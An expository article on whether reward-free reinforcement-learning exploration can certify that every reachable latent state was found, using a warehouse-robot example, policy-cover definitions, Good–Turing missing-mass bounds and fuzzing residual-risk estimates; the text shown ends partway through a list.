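# Certifying that reward-free exploration has found every reachable latent state

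## Latent states, reward-free exploration and what there is to certify

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions in an environment, observing what follows and adjusting. Often the agent cannot observe its situation directly. For example, a robot with a camera receives images, and two images of the same spot rarely match pixel for pixel. Yet what can happen next depends on only a few facts, such as where the robot is and whether it is carrying a box. Each possible combination of those facts is a latent state of the environment.

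Reward-free exploration means collecting data before the task is fixed. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the protocol for states that the agent can see. In the exploration phase, the agent explores the environment without any reward signal. In the planning phase, it must compute good behaviour for whatever reward function it is then given, without interacting with the environment again. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, still have the same goal of near-optimal behaviour under any reward revealed after exploration.

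People may want to use such data to build a model of the environment and check whether some behaviour leads to a dangerous state. This safety check can only cover latent states that exploration found, so it also needs a coverage certificate. The certificate is a statement about which reachable latent states exploration could have missed, and it holds with stated confidence under stated assumptions.

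### A robot with ten latent states

For example, a robot in a small warehouse starts every run at its charging dock and makes three decisions, each "left" or "right". Ten latent states capture everything about its situation that affects what comes next.

| Layer | Latent states | Highest probability of getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dock | 1 |
| 2 | main aisle; side aisle | 1; 1 |
| 3 | shelf; packing table; top of the ramp | 1; 1; 0.5 |
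| 4 | shelf, loaded; packing table, loaded; foot of the ramp; over the ramp's edge | 1; 1; 0.5; 0.001 |

Most moves have only one possible outcome. Left from the dock leads to the main aisle, and from there left leads to the shelf and right to the packing table, where the robot picks up a box whatever it does next. Right from the dock leads to the side aisle. From there, left leads to the packing table, while right gets the robot over a slippery threshold to the top of the ramp half the time and sends it sliding back to the packing table the other half. From the top of the ramp, left always brings the robot safely to the foot. Right does too, except in 2 cases out of 1,000, when the robot ends up in the dangerous state, with a wheel over the edge.

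This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. An episode is one run from the dock, the horizon H is the number of steps in an episode (here 4), and a layer is the set of latent states possible at a given step. S is the number of latent states (here 10), and A is the number of actions (here 2).

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. For each latent state s, the maximum reaching probability μ(s) is the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching s in an episode. The best policy for reaching the edge turns right three times and gets there with probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. A robot that flips a coin for every turn gets there once in 8,000 episodes on average. The minimum reachability, η_min, is the smallest μ(s) over all latent states. Here it is 0.001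 because of the edge, and without that state it would be 0.5.

### From camera images to latent states

The robot doesn't see these names. It gets an image at every step and has to work out the rest, which is possible only if the images carry enough information. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Block MDP to make this precise. A Block MDP is an MDP with a small, finite set of latent states and possibly infinitely many observations, in which each observation can come from only one latent state. In the robot's case, every image the camera could take corresponds to one of ten latent states, and images from the same state can differ in lighting and clutter.

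It follows that a perfect decoder exists, a function that maps every image to its latent state. The robot has to learn a decoder from data. It searches a class of candidates, such as neural networks of a certain shape, and the proofs assume that the perfect decoder is among them. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, show that under this assumption the number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders and does not depend on the number of different images.

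The block assumption can fail in ordinary ways. If the camera points forward and the wheels are out of view, the view from the foot of the ramp may be the same as the view from over its edge, and no decoder can distinguish the two. Du and colleagues concede that the assumption looks severe, but argue that efficient learning is impossible without it if the reward may depend on the latent state in arbitrary ways. A safety check depends on the assumption at least as much, because "dangerous" is a property of the latent state.

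### Three definitions of a policy cover

We can use μ(s) to define "explored well" exactly. A policy cover is a set of policies that between them reach the latent states about as often as possible. Suppose the robot's set contains three fixed routes, left-left, left-right and right-right-left (the third turn on the first two does not matter). These routes reach nine of the ten states, each with its maximum probability, but never reach the tenth, the edge. Whether this set counts as a policy cover depends on whose definition one uses.

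Du and colleagues allow an additive error, so for every state s, some policy in the set must reach s with probability at least μ(s) − ε. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) allows a multiplicative error, so that probability must be at least α·μ(s), where α is a fraction such as 1/2. Mhammedi and colleagues keep the fraction but apply it only to states with μ(s) at least ε. A set of policies that meets this condition is an (α, ε)-policy cover.

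| Definition | Some policy in the set reaches s with probability | Guarantee for the edge, μ(s) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | at least μ(s) − ε, for every s | ε = 0.01: none. ε = 0.0001: at least 0.0009 |
| Misra and colleagues | at least α·μ(s), for every s | α = 1/2: at least 0.0005 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | at least α·μ(s), for every s with μ(s) ≥ ε | α = 1/4, ε = 0.01: none. α = 1/4, ε = 0.001: at least 0.00025 |

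So with ε = 0.01, the three routes form a cover under both the additive and the thresholded definitions. The additive condition holds because 0.001 − 0.01 is negative, so even a policy that never reaches the edge satisfies it. The routes fail the purely multiplicative definition for every α above zero. Replacing right-right-left with right-right-right fixes this. The robot then reaches the edge with the maximum probability of 0.001, and its probability of reaching the foot of the ramp drops only from 0.5 to 0.499.

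An additive cover with error ε is also a (1/2, 2ε)-policy cover, because it visits any state where μ(s) ≥ 2ε with probability at least μ(s)/2. The converse fails badly for states that are easy to reach. A thresholded cover with α = 1/4 may reach the top of the ramp in one episode out of eight when one in two was possible, an additive error of 0.375. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that setting ε = 0 in the thresholded definition gives the multiplicative one. They say the purpose of the threshold is to let an algorithm "sacrifice" states that no policy reaches easily.

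A guarantee also depends on what information an algorithm needs before it can deliver such a cover. The additive definition permits a large ε, but the theorem that Du and colleagues prove for their algorithm requires ε to be at most of the order of η_min cubed, divided further by powers of the numbers of states and actions. For the robot that means an ε of roughly 10⁻¹³ or less, and a cover with an ε that small does reach the edge. Misra and colleagues require the user to supply a number no larger than η_min. Somebody who has seen nine states, all easy to reach, might reasonably supply 0.5, and then the theorem no longer applies. Only the thresholded guarantee of Mhammedi and colleagues needs no lower bound on η_min, but it covers fewer states.

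The thresholded form has since become the usual target. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025), a study of the computational difficulty of reinforcement learning, describes reward-free exploration in Block MDPs as computing an (α, ε)-policy cover.

### Three claims that sound alike

After exploration someone may report that the robot "has covered the state space". That can mean at least three things.

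- **Complete discovery:** exploration found every reachable latent state.
- **Discovery above ε:** exploration found every latent state with μ(s) at least ε.
- **Sufficiency for reward:** the states found are enough to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function.

Du and colleagues prove a strong form of complete discovery. They show that, within each layer, the discovered states match the true ones one-to-one and a decoder labels nearly all images correctly. The proof requires a positive η_min and sample sizes chosen according to its value. Without such a lower bound, no finite amount of data can support the claim, since a state could always be too rare for the data to reveal. Discovery above ε doesn't need the bound, but it leaves open whether the rarer states have been found.

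Exploration can be sufficient for reward without finding every reachable state. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ. Insignificant states are reached so rarely under any policy that they barely change the expected total reward, so a planner can leave them out. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, a planner that leaves out the edge loses at most 0.001 out of a possible 4. To get a policy within ε of the best, Jin and colleagues set δ at ε/(2SH²), and Mhammedi and colleagues arrive at the same threshold for hidden states. With S = 10, H = 4 and a tolerance of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.0016, and the edge falls below it. An algorithm could therefore meet its reward guarantee without ever producing an image of this dangerous state.

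This is the right way to save effort on ordinary tasks, but it causes two problems for a safety check. First, the check is meant to determine whether an accident can happen and how likely it is. A model that lacks the edge gives an accident probability of exactly zero for every policy, including right-right-right, where the true probability is 0.001. Second, the penalty for an accident can be so large that even a small probability matters. If a crash cancels the reward from 10,000 deliveries, a probability of 0.001 gives an expected loss of 10 deliveries per episode, which is more than the robot could earn.

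The reward guarantee covers this case if every reward is divided by 10,000, so that the crash fits on the 0-to-1 scale. The tolerance must then shrink by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.00005, which lowers the threshold to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The guarantee then in effect requires discovery above a very small ε, and whoever sets that ε must already know how bad the worst unseen accident could be.

A guarantee for every reward function covers the one that gives a reward of 1 for ending up over the edge and 0 otherwise. A policy within ε of the best for that reward must end up there with probability at least μ(s) − ε, which is the additive condition of Du and colleagues. This condition guarantees nothing when μ(s) is at most ε.

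That leaves the two discovery claims as the basis for a safety check. The check holds as it is if discovery is complete, but needs an allowance for states that may have been missed if discovery is guaranteed only above ε. In that case, the probability of reaching any given missed state in an episode is below ε under every policy.

### Missed states and merged states

So far, "found" has meant that some policy reaches the state. But a policy cover is a set of policies and doesn't label what they reach. A latent state can be absent from the learned model because the robot never visited it (a missed state) or because the robot visited it but the decoder gave its images another state's label (a merged state).

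Suppose the robot runs right-right-right 10,000 times. It should go over the edge about ten times, so pictures of the accident are probably in the data. If the decoder assigns them to "foot of the ramp", the model has nine states, just as it would if the accident had never occurred. Someone looking only at the list of states cannot tell these cases apart. A better decoder can recover a merged state from existing data, but finding a missed state requires new episodes.

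Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give a clear example of a missed state in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Latent safety filters check a robot's proposed actions by predicting their consequences with a model learned from images. In the example, a simulated car has to avoid two regions, but the training data never show it entering one of them. When the model simulates a drive into that region, the car jumps out of it and reappears somewhere safe, so the filter rates the drive as harmless. They explain that such models tend to map unfamiliar situations onto familiar representations, so a state missed in training becomes a merged one in use.

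Rare states are also the easiest to merge, at least under some training methods. Misra and colleagues consider an environment with two latent states whose observations are strings of bits, where the first bit gives the state and the rest are coin flips. An autoencoder, a network that learns by compressing and reconstructing observations, can store only one bit. Storing a coin-flip bit prevents a reconstruction error half the time, whereas storing the state bit prevents one only as often as the rarer state occurs, because guessing the common state is right the rest of the time. If the rarer state occurs once in 1,000 observations, the training objective strongly favours discarding the state bit.

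Merging two latent states under one label can also cause an algorithm to miss one of them. Another common method learns a representation by predicting the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Misra and colleagues construct an environment with two final states that this method need not distinguish, because the previous observation and the fact that the agent is now in one of the two are enough to determine the action. The method can therefore predict perfectly while giving both states the same label. The algorithm then looks for a policy that reaches this label as often as possible. It may choose one that always reaches the same one of the two states, which is optimal by this measure but never visits the other.

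A merge forces a safety filter to choose between two errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) explains that a filter that sees only the learned representation must treat two states alike if they share one. If the foot of the ramp and its edge have the same label, the filter either accepts both or refuses both, and if it refuses both, the robot can't use the ramp. The paper also distinguishes information that the encoder (the part that turns an image into a representation) discarded, which a second encoder can recover, from information that was never in the image, which requires a better camera.

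Some merges are not clearly mistakes. Misra and colleagues call two observations kinematically inseparable if the ratio of their probabilities is the same after every earlier situation and action, and if both lead to the same places with the same probabilities. If the images at the foot of the ramp differ only in whether a lamp happened to be on, one may count one latent state or two, and no data could show which count is right. "Every latent state" therefore means every state that differs from the others in how the agent gets there or in where it leads.

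The warehouse robot passes this test only narrowly. Its dangerous state and the foot of the ramp are both in the last layer, so no states follow them, and they are separable only because a left turn at the top of the ramp can lead to one but never the other. If right were the only way down, the two would be kinematically inseparable, and an algorithm could truthfully report that it had found every state while giving a safe arrival and a crash the same label. Without a reward signal, nothing would mark the crash as harmful, so someone would have to label the images themselves to distinguish the two.

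## What visit counts can show about a state never seen

Suppose a second warehouse has nine states and is identical to the ten-state one, except that a right turn at the top of the ramp always ends safely at the foot. A robot explores one of the two, finds nine states and claims to have found them all. The claim is true in the nine-state warehouse and false in the ten-state one, so to justify it the robot needs data that differ between them.

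### Two warehouses with the same data

If the same explorer runs in both warehouses with the same random draws, both robots receive the same images, choose the same actions and store the same data until the robot in the ten-state warehouse goes over the edge. This happens when it turns right at the top of the ramp and a draw between 0 and 1 comes out below 0.002. In the nine-state warehouse, the same draw changes nothing.

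How soon the explorer reaches the extra state depends on its policies, and it may choose each episode's policy using everything it has seen so far. But μ(s) is the maximum probability of reaching the state over all policies, so no choice reaches it with probability above η = μ(s). Each episode therefore misses the state with probability at least 1 − η, whatever happened before. The probability that n episodes in a row miss it, leaving the two data sets identical, is at least (1 − η)ⁿ.

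For η = 0.0001, an explorer has at least about a 37% chance of missing the state in 10,000 episodes. About 30,000 episodes would reduce that chance to 5%, but only if the explorer happens to run the best policy every time.

| Highest probability of reaching the state, η | Minimum chance of missing it in 10,000 episodes | Minimum number of episodes for a 95% chance of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
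| 0.0001 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 3 million |
| 0.00000001 | 99.99% | 300 million |

Suppose a rule uses the data from n episodes to either certify complete discovery or decline, and in every possible warehouse it issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time. For any n, we can choose η small enough that the data from the two warehouses agree with probability 99.99%. In the ten-state warehouse, a certificate issued after nine states is false, so the rule can issue one at most 5% of the time. It can therefore issue one at most 5.01% of the time in the nine-state warehouse. Since η can be made even smaller, the limit in the nine-state warehouse is 5%.

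A rule with this guarantee must therefore refuse to certify at least 95% of the time, even when the robot has found everything. A rule that ignored the data and certified at random one time in 20 would do just as well. The same limit applies if the robot decides when to stop, as long as it eventually does.

Jin and colleagues illustrate their idea of insignificant states with a five-state example, in which the best policy reaches one state with probability 10⁻⁶ and no policy can reach another. After 10,000 episodes, an explorer has a 99% chance of having visited neither. Both visit counts are then zero, so they don't show which of the two states is reachable.

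The same limit applies to single transitions. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that finite samples cannot rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability. They give the example of tossing a coin repeatedly. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can show which is true.

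A missed state with a tiny η matters less when episodes have a fixed length, because it adds at most η to the probability of an accident in each episode. But the risk accumulates over many episodes. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per episode has a 63% chance of at least one accident in a million episodes.

### The rule of three

Visit counts can support the claim that any unseen state is rare, though they can't prove that none exists. The simplest tool for this is the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on its probability per trial.

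Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives the bound. An event with probability θ stays absent from n trials with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives nθ ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. If θ were larger than 3/n, the chance of never seeing the event in n trials would be below 5%. Suppose the robot has a 0.001 probability of going over the edge each time it drives right-right-right. It has a 14% chance of never going over in 2,000 tries. If that happens, the bound is 3/2,000 = 0.0015, which is above the true value.

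This bound works for one event named in advance. A coverage certificate has to bound all unseen states at once, which makes it more likely that at least one of the bounds fails. Painsky gives an example from New Zealand, where the health ministry counted 58 new cancer cases among Maori females under 30 in 2006. The ministry's study distinguished 75 types of cancer, and only 37 of them occurred. For a single absent type, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% of cases. The standard correction for k types divides the permitted error of 0.05 by k, so the bound becomes ln(k/0.05)/n, which is about 12.6% for k = 75 and n = 58. Calculating this bound requires knowing k, and the bound grows as k increases.

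Painsky derives a bound that doesn't depend on k, and for these numbers it is about 9%. This is possible because probabilities sum to 1. However many types there are, at most eleven can each account for 9% of cases or more, and only those can violate the bound.

This applies to latent states because the robot is in exactly one state of each layer per episode. After 10,000 episodes under one fixed policy, Painsky's formula gives an upper bound of about 0.001 on the probability of reaching any single unseen state in a given layer. For a state named in advance, the bound is 0.0003.

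These bounds hold only for the policy the robot ran. If it drove left-left 10,000 times, the edge has a probability of at most 0.0003 under left-left. That bound is correct, since the true probability is zero, but it does not limit the edge's probability under right-right-right.

Random exploration helps a little. Whichever three turns a policy makes, a robot that flips a coin for every turn makes the same three with probability 1/8. No policy can therefore reach a state more than eight times as often as the coin-flipping robot does. If 10,000 coin-flip episodes never end over the edge, then every policy's probability of going over is at most 8 × 0.0003 = 0.0024. The factor doubles with every decision. With 30 decisions it exceeds a billion, and the robot needs more than three billion episodes before the bound drops below 1. Jin and colleagues likewise note that a random walk can take exponential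 time to reach the far corner of an environment. Algorithms that explore layer by layer avoid this problem by learning how to reach the states in one layer and then exploring from those states.

### Estimating the total probability of unseen states

A bound on the probability of each unseen state does not show their total probability. A thousand unseen states with a probability of 0.00001 each are together reached in one episode out of 100 on average. The missing mass is the total probability of all unseen states under a given way of sampling. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of states seen exactly once divided by the number of samples.

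The Good-Turing estimator comes from wartime codebreaking. McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* recounts that part of the key for the German navy's Enigma machine was a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book. Operators tended to open the book at the same places, so some entries came up repeatedly. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry had been used before, and I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953 with Turing's permission.

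Suppose our robot moves to a much larger warehouse and runs 1,000 episodes under a fixed policy. The episodes end in 30 different states, 22 of them reached several times and 8 only once. The estimated probability that the next episode ends in a new state is 8/1,000, or 1 in 125.

The Good–Turing estimate works because each episode can serve as a fresh test of what the other 999 missed. An episode's final state is absent from the other 999 exactly when it occurs once in the full data. The estimate is the fraction of episodes for which this is true. Its expected value is at least the expected missing mass and exceeds it by at most 1/n.

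A single estimate can still be off by a lot. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ (states seen once)/n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n).

This bound holds for every distribution, including those with infinitely many states. But with n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.29, so an estimate of 0.8% comes with an upper bound of 30%. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) proves a tighter version, which adds about 0.05 at 10,000 samples, compared with 0.09 for the older one. The tighter version still needs about 25 million samples to bring the added term down to 0.001.

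A better estimator wouldn't help much. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that Good–Turing's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 0.25/n. With 10,000 samples, any estimator therefore has a typical error of at least half a percentage point on the distributions that are hardest for it.

In the small warehouse, the estimate can be zero and still be wrong. If the coin-flipping robot runs 1,000 episodes, about 250 will end in the loaded shelf state, 625 in the loaded packing table state and 125 at the foot of the ramp. There is an 88% chance that the robot never goes over the edge. In that case, no final state occurs exactly once, so the estimate is 0, but the true missing mass is 1/8,000.

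Both error bounds also assume that n is fixed in advance. Kueffner and colleagues explain that a procedure that samples until its confidence interval is narrow enough may return an interval that excludes the true value, even if each interval would have been valid at a sample size chosen beforehand. They find this error in most earlier work on their own problem, estimating how likely an MDP is to reach given states. A robot that stops as soon as its Good–Turing estimate drops below 0.1% makes a similar mistake. The rule of three remains valid no matter when the robot stops, because for an event with probability θ, it can fail only if the first 3/θ trials all miss the event, which has a probability of about 5%.

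### Samples from one long run

The Good–Turing estimate relies on independent samples. Episodes that start at the dock and follow a fixed policy are independent, but successive camera images within an episode are not. If the robot stays in a rare state for 100 images, counting images would count that one visit 100 times.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that the Good–Turing estimate can be far too low on a sticky Markov chain. A Markov chain is an MDP with no actions to choose. At each step, this one stays where it is with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to a state chosen uniformly from k states. With p = 0.01 and k = 1,000,000, a run of 10,000 steps visits about 100 different states, so the missing mass is 99.99%. A state appears exactly once only if the chain jumps in and immediately jumps out again, which happens about once in the run, so the Good–Turing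 estimate is about 0.01%. More data doesn't reliably correct the estimate if the number of states grows with the length of the run.

To decide whether the state at some step is new, their estimator leaves out that step and its neighbours and looks for the state in the rest of the run. The window left out has to be longer than the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the chain's position no longer depends on where it started. The mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to the mixing time divided by the run length n, apart from a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states. In effect, a run of 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 100 is worth about 100 independent samples.

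The difficulty for a certificate is then justifying the mixing time. Suppose the warehouse has a wing that the robot enters once in a million steps and then rarely leaves. The robot can spend half its time there in the long run, which makes the mixing time enormous, but a run of 10,000 steps would almost certainly never reach the wing. Assuming a mixing time of 100 therefore means assuming that no such wing exists.

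### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have used Good–Turing on a problem much like ours. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and security holes, and testers need to know what they can conclude when it finds none. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports Hamlet and Taylor's answer that no amount of fuzzing justifies any degree of confidence that no vulnerability exists. The two-warehouse argument leads to the same conclusion for a program that could contain an arbitrarily rare bug.

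Böhme instead estimates the probability that the next input makes the program behave in a new way, such as by taking a new path through its code. He treats inputs as insects caught in a rainforest and behaviours as species. An ecologist can estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species without knowing which species are missing. If every bug would count as new behaviour, this probability is an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals a bug. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs with the fuzzer AFL, for a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found fairly low bias that shrank as the number of inputs grew.

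If testers can recognise every bug when it occurs, and every input comes from the same distribution, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound on the residual risk than the one Bubeck and colleagues prove for the missing mass. After 300 million inputs without a bug, the rule of three bounds the risk at 10⁻⁸, while their bound would need more than 10¹⁷ inputs to reach that level. Similarly, if a robot has a sensor that reliably detects a wheel over the edge, the rule can bound the probability of that accident under the current policy without counting latent states. Counting is still useful for dangers that nobody anticipated, because no sensor will have been built to detect them.

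But most modern fuzzers don't draw from a fixed distribution. A greybox fuzzer such as AFL keeps inputs that reached new code and modifies them to get further, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk, and that an engineer who uses them to decide when to stop might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the intended level. This need not contradict the 2018 result, because an estimator can become accurate eventually and still be far too low when someone decides to stop.

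Reward-free explorers also adapt, so pooling their data causes the same problem. Suppose a robot spends 9,000 episodes in the two aisles and finds nothing unusual. It then learns to reach a new part of the warehouse and sees ten states once each in the next 1,000 episodes. The pooled estimate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, but the estimate for the robot's current behavior is 10/1,000, or 1%.

Good–Turing can also overestimate. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one input usually runs through many pieces of code, and that some pieces can only run after others. In their example, the first input covers 23 pieces, which gives an estimate of 23.0, although the estimate is supposed to bound a probability. The 100th input enters a long branch for the first time, and the number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Lee and Böhme instead count the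 inputs that contain at least one piece seen only once. After the 100th input there are three of these, for an estimate of 3%. On real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth of Good–Turing's. An explorer can likewise count the episodes that contain at least one state seen only once, because a robot that enters a new aisle will usually see several new states on the same trip.

### The same unseen state under another policy

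Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would hold only under the exploration policy. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states this restriction explicitly for fuzzing, where the estimate covers only vulnerabilities that an attacker might find with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. An attacker with a better fuzzer samples from a different distribution, so the estimate doesn't apply.

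A state can contribute almost nothing to the missing mass under the exploring policy even though another policy reaches it every time. Suppose a lift in the warehouse opens only after a particular sequence of 20 left and right turns. A robot that chooses each turn by coin flip completes the sequence about once in a million episodes, so the floor above contributes about 0.000001 to its missing mass. After 10,000 episodes, the robot has a 99% chance of never having seen that floor. A policy that makes the right turns reaches it in every episode, so the missing mass under that policy is 1. The floor therefore has μ(s) = 1, the highest possible value of the measure that matters for a coverage certificate.

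One could keep a separate estimate for each policy. Bubeck and colleagues do this for power-grid security. Operators may have only minutes to work out which of more than 100,000 possible faults could bring down the network, and simulating them all takes too long. Engineers can build several probability distributions that favour suspicious faults, but sampling from any one of them tends to find only some of the dangerous faults. For each distribution, their algorithm estimates the probability that the next draw will be a dangerous fault not yet found. It adds an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for distributions it has used less, and draws from the distribution with the highest total. One measure of success is the time until the missing mass of dangerous faults is below a chosen level under every distribution.

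Applying this analysis to policies instead of distributions comes close to what a certificate needs, but there can be too many policies to test. The small warehouse has six states in which the robot's decision can matter, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fix an action in each. With 60 such states, there are more than 10¹⁸. The analysis also assumes that no two distributions can produce the same dangerous fault, but policies that start at the same dock share most of their states. This is why exploration algorithms look for a small policy cover instead of testing policies one by one.

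### Facts that would rule out the second warehouse

The impossibility proof holds only if both warehouses are possible. Outside knowledge can rule out one of them, and how much this helps depends on what is known.

**A lower bound on reachability.** Suppose an engineer can show that every latent state has μ(s) of at least 0.001. The coin-flipping robot then reaches each state with probability at least 0.001/8 = 0.000125 per episode. Each layer can contain at most 8,000 such states, because the probabilities of reaching them sum to no more than 1. Adding up the chances of missing each state shows that about 105,000 episodes are enough to see every state with 95% confidence. After that many episodes, the robot may claim complete discovery without knowing how many states there are.

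However, the bound concerns states that may never have been seen. The robot can collect identical data in both warehouses even though their minimum reachability differs, so exploration can't establish the bound. It has to come from another source, such as the design of the machine or the source code of a simulator. A known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, p_min, would also do, since it implies that μ(s) is at least p_min raised to the power of the number of steps it takes to reach s.

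**The exact number of states.** If the robot knows that exactly ten states are reachable, it can rule out the nine-state warehouse. Once it has seen ten, it can stop and claim complete discovery with certainty rather than 95% confidence. But knowing the number doesn't limit how long this takes, because finding the tenth state takes at least 1/η episodes on average, and η can be arbitrarily small. Until then, the robot knows that one state is missing but not where it is, how rare it is or whether it is dangerous.

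The count also has to include only reachable states. Multiplying ten positions by two options for carrying a box gives 20, but if the robot can never carry a box in some of those positions, it will wait forever for states that no policy reaches. When states are hidden, the robot counts the labels its decoder assigns, and these may not match the states. If there are ten states, a decoder that merges two of them never produces ten labels. A decoder that splits one state in two, say because a lamp is sometimes on, produces ten labels after only nine states, and the robot certifies complete discovery before it has found the edge.

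**An upper bound on the number of states.** An upper bound is easier to obtain, but knowing that there are at most 12 states rules out neither warehouse, so certification remains impossible unless the robot happens to find all 12. The bound does improve the estimate of how much probability the unseen states have. Suppose the last layer has at most ten states, and the coin-flipping robot has seen three of them in 10,000 episodes. The corrected rule of three gives each unseen state a probability of at most 0.00053, so the seven that may be missing have at most 0.0037 between them. The bound from Bubeck and colleagues, which works for any number of states, gives about 0.05. An upper bound also reduces the number of episodes needed when a reachability bound is available. If the robot knows that the whole warehouse has at most ten states and that each has μ(s) of at least 0.001, it needs about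 42,000 coin-flip episodes instead of 105,000.

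## Reward-free exploration when states are observed directly

Flipping a coin at every turn works for exploring a warehouse with three decisions but not one with 30. A robot can do much better if it learns how to reach each state. This is easiest when it can observe its state directly, for instance by reading markers on the floor, because it can then count its visits to each state without a decoder. It also starts with a full list of states, but it still has to learn which ones it can reach, by what route and how often.

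Jin and colleagues solved reward-free exploration for directly observed states without assuming a lower bound on reachability. The algorithms for hidden states by Du and colleagues and by Misra and colleagues both need such a bound.

### Significant states

Jin and colleagues avoid the assumption by guaranteeing results only for δ-significant states. A state is δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their five-state example, setting δ = 10⁻⁵ excludes s₂, which the best policy reaches with probability 10⁻⁶, and s₄, which no policy reaches. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁷ makes s₂ significant, but s₄ remains insignificant for every δ above zero.

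The algorithm tries to reach every state, including s₂, whatever the threshold δ is, and it may well find s₂ by luck. A smaller δ makes it try for longer and extends the guarantee to more states.

### One reward for each state

The exploration phase has no reward from outside, so the algorithm makes up its own.

1. For each state s and step h, define a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else. A policy's expected reward is then its probability of reaching s at that step, and the best possible value is μ(s).
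2. Run a standard learner called EULER on this reward for N₀ episodes and keep all the policies it tried.
3. Change each of these policies so that it picks a random action once it is in s at step h.
4. Pool the policies for all states and steps. For each of N further episodes, draw one policy at random from the pool, run it and record what happens.

EULER is a regret-minimising learner, which means that it limits the total reward it loses compared with running the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithms, Jin and colleagues show that the average policy from step 2 falls short of μ(s) by at most a constant times

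√(SAH · μ(s)/N₀) + S²AH⁴/N₀.

If N₀ is large enough to bring this below μ(s)/2, the average policy reaches s at least half as often as the best one. Because μ(s) appears under the square root, N₀ has to grow only in proportion to 1/μ(s) to make both terms small enough. A learner without this property would need N₀ to grow in proportion to 1/μ(s)². For the warehouse robot's edge, where μ(s) = 0.001, these factors are 1,000 and 1,000,000. To cover every δ-significant state, N₀ has to be of order S²AH⁴/δ.

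The pool is therefore a (1/2, δ)-policy cover. The guarantee is weaker for a policy drawn at random from the pool, because only one in SH was trained to reach s at step h, and the random action in step 3 weakens it by another factor of A. Multiplying the factors 2, SH and A gives the theorem that, for every δ-significant state and every action, no policy visits that pair more than 2SAH times as often as the pool does.

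In the ten-state warehouse, 2SAH is 160. For reaching a state, regardless of the action the robot takes there, the factor is 2SH = 80, so a robot using policies from the pool should go over the edge at least once in 80,000 episodes on average. The coin-flipping robot does so once in 8,000. Learning the policies also takes many episodes. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 2 billion for all states and steps together, before constants and logarithms.

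These numbers are large for ten states, but they grow slowly. With 300 states and 30 decisions, 2SH is 18,600, while coin flips lose a factor of more than a billion. Going from 30 decisions to 60 multiplies the H⁵ factor in the total data needed for learning by about 30, and the coin-flip factor by another billion.

### What a visit count of zero shows

The theorem concerns data quality, but we can turn it into a coverage certificate. Each recorded episode has a chance of at least δ/(2SH) of reaching any given δ-significant state, so N independent episodes are unlikely to all miss it when N is large. The rule of three applies, with a correction for checking SH combinations of state and step. For the warehouse and δ = 0.001, about 535,000 recorded episodes are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that every unvisited state has μ(s) below 0.001. The learning phase adds a small failure probability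 to the 5%.

This is discovery above a threshold, and it doesn't require knowing η_min. It still doesn't show whether an unvisited state can be reached at all, as s₂ can.

The certificate also depends on having a list of the states, because a robot that doesn't know how many states there are can't run a separate learner for each one.

### Why rare states barely change the reward

After exploration, the planner estimates each transition probability by the fraction of recorded cases in which it occurred. For insignificant states it may have no data, so its model of what follows them can be completely wrong. Jin and colleagues bound the damage like this:

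- A wrong prediction at one step changes the expected reward by at most H, because no more than H steps remain and each pays at most 1.
- At any given step, a policy is in some insignificant state with probability at most Sδ, since there are at most S of them and each has a probability below δ.
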